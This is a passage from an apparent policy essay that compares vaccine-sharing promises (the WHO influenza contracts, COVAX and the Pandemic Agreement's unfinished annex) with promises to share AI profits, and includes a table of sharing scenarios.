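The payments have continued for years, but the promise of vaccines is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, which the contracts don't cover. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites a 2019 article in *The Milbank Quarterly* which concluded that in a pandemic the framework would probably deliver virus samples but was highly unlikely to deliver the promised benefits.

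One reason for doubt is that the contracts apply to physical samples. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework's definition of the materials leaves out genetic sequence data. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample, using a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online. A company that did the same for influenza might never have to sign a contract. This matters less for the 17 makers that have already signed.

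The more serious weakness is that each contract is subject to the export rules of the country where the maker operates. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the WHO's access to its 11% would shrink if governments closed their borders to vaccines, as happened during COVID-19.

### COVAX

The WHO, Gavi and the vaccine research fund CEPI set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and divide them among countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most at-risk fifth of each country's population. It had delivered a little over 900 million by then, and delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022.

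COVAX started without the money to place large orders, while rich countries could pay at once. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in July 2020, and COVAX signed for 40 million six months later. By November 2020, countries with about 14% of the world's people had reserved about half of the doses that the leading makers expected to produce. Some had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over, partly because they didn't know which vaccines would work.

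Export controls then blocked doses that COVAX had already ordered. Its most important supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government suspended exports, and COVAX received almost nothing more from the institute until late November. India is not a rich country, and its own people were dying in large numbers. COVAX might have coped if richer governments had replaced the Indian doses, but they were protecting their own supply.

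During the first months of 2021, the United States exported almost none of the vaccine made there. The European Union required export licences from January, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU still exported vaccines on a large scale, mostly to countries that had paid for their own orders.

Rich countries later donated a lot of surplus vaccine, but often close to its expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they could not use them in time.

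According to Rawlings and colleagues, high-income countries fully vaccinated 70% of their people within 12 months, while low-income countries vaccinated 4%. They cite a model in which equal sharing would have reduced infections over the first six months by 26% in low-income countries and 15% in high-income countries. If that is right, rich countries also harmed themselves by keeping doses, because the virus kept spreading and mutating abroad. Their leaders answered to voters who wanted to be vaccinated first.

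### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes during a pandemic. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices.

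The agreement can't take effect until governments finish an annex on how countries will share viruses and what they will get in return. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and extended it by a year. On 13 November they reaffirmed that they would finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, has left the WHO and is not taking part.

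The main dispute is over when companies become bound. More than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, proposed standard contracts in December 2025 (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They want the terms settled before anyone gets a virus. The European Union accepts binding contracts but has resisted writing complete ones into the annex. It and other industrialised countries argue that imposing the full terms from the earliest stage of research would slow scientists, burden small companies and encourage everyone to get viruses elsewhere.

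The two sides also disagree about who should hold the viruses and data. African governments want each country or region to keep its own and release them only to manufacturers that have signed. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases and give different users different kinds of access. At the September round, the EU's negotiator criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach", Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. When talks resumed in November, it added that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

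China belongs to that group, so it supports binding contracts for sharing vaccines, even though recipients could not enforce its own offers to share AI. A government's view of binding promises seems to depend a good deal on whether it expects to give or to receive.

### Why some promises held better than others

Indonesia got governments to negotiate because it had viruses they badly needed. This kind of leverage is unreliable, since a virus that spreads soon becomes available elsewhere. In 2009 so many countries had H1N1 and shared it unconditionally that nobody could bargain with it. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. The virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect their own samples, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts.

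Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes using control over sales instead. A company can get a virus from many places, but it needs approval from a country's regulator to sell a vaccine there. Governments could therefore make sharing vaccines a condition of approval, without having to prove where the company got the virus. However, a poor country that refused to approve a vaccine during a pandemic would mainly hurt its own people. The threat would be much stronger from American and European regulators, but they answer to governments that would have less vaccine for their own citizens if companies had to share it.

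A promise to share is easier to make before anyone knows how much it will require. Vaccine makers signed the influenza contracts when there was no pandemic and no customers were waiting, just as a firm would sign the Windfall Clause before it had a windfall. They promised a percentage of whatever they produced, so the WHO would receive more doses as output grew. COVAX, by contrast, had to compete for a fixed number of doses against richer buyers who had started earlier.

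The yearly payments have probably lasted because the two sides need each other every year. Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers regularly need new viruses from the network and would not want to damage their relationship with the WHO. A promise that falls due once, after a breakthrough, has no such recurring need to support it.

An early contract still doesn't help a country if the government where the vaccine is made blocks exports. In 2009 Canada bought its vaccine from a Canadian company because it feared that other governments would restrict exports. Factories in more countries would help, and the Pandemic Agreement lists licences for manufacturers in developing countries among the options that the annex should include. But a factory mainly protects the country it is in. The Serum Institute supplied little vaccine to Africa in mid-2021 because Indians had first claim on its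 output.

The influenza contracts and COVAX's purchases could not bind the governments that controlled exports. Article 12 says the annex should make exporting vaccines easier but does not forbid governments from stopping exports. The next promise could therefore fail in the same way, even if every manufacturer wanted to keep it.

### Where AI differs

Governments have to keep a promise to share vaccines during an emergency, when each dose sent abroad leaves one fewer for frightened citizens at home. A country that promised to share its AI profits would have to do so only after the AI had worked and made it much richer. Software is also easy to copy, so governments would be less afraid of the kind of shortage that led them to keep their vaccines. They might still compete for the computing power to run the models, or withhold AI from a rival for military reasons.

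Delay would also do less harm. A vaccine that comes a year late may arrive after most people have caught the disease, whereas AI income could continue indefinitely. The table applies the terms and results of the vaccine promises to the two-group example:

| Transfer of the developer's gain from AI | Non-developer countries' cutoff |
|---|---|
| 11%, the share of influenza vaccine that the WHO has secured | 6.4% |
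| 20%, the Pandemic Agreement's target, if all of it were free | 9.7% |
| 65% promised, but only 46% of that delivered, as with COVAX | 12.5% |
| 65% paid in full, starting a year late | 19.0% |
| 65% paid in full and on time | 19.3% |

A year's wait barely changes the cutoff, so a government that never pays is a bigger concern for recipients of AI profits than one that pays late. The first two rows also suggest that the amount shared may be small. After years of negotiation over a product that saves lives, governments have agreed only to aim to share a fifth of output, and only half of that would have to be free.

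Vaccines have the advantage of coming from many countries. If ten countries each owed a tenth of the 65% transfer, and each had an independent 50% chance of paying, the other countries' cutoff would be about 13%, compared with 11% if a single developer country owed everything. In a real pandemic the chances are not independent, since every government is tempted to close its borders at the same time during a shortage. But recipients of AI profits would depend on the United States and perhaps China, and most have nothing as useful to withhold as a new virus.

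Rich countries also had a selfish reason to share vaccines, because fewer infections abroad meant fewer at home, but most of them still supplied their own people first. A country that developed AI and shared the profits abroad would get no such protection, because the catastrophic risk from AI would already have passed.
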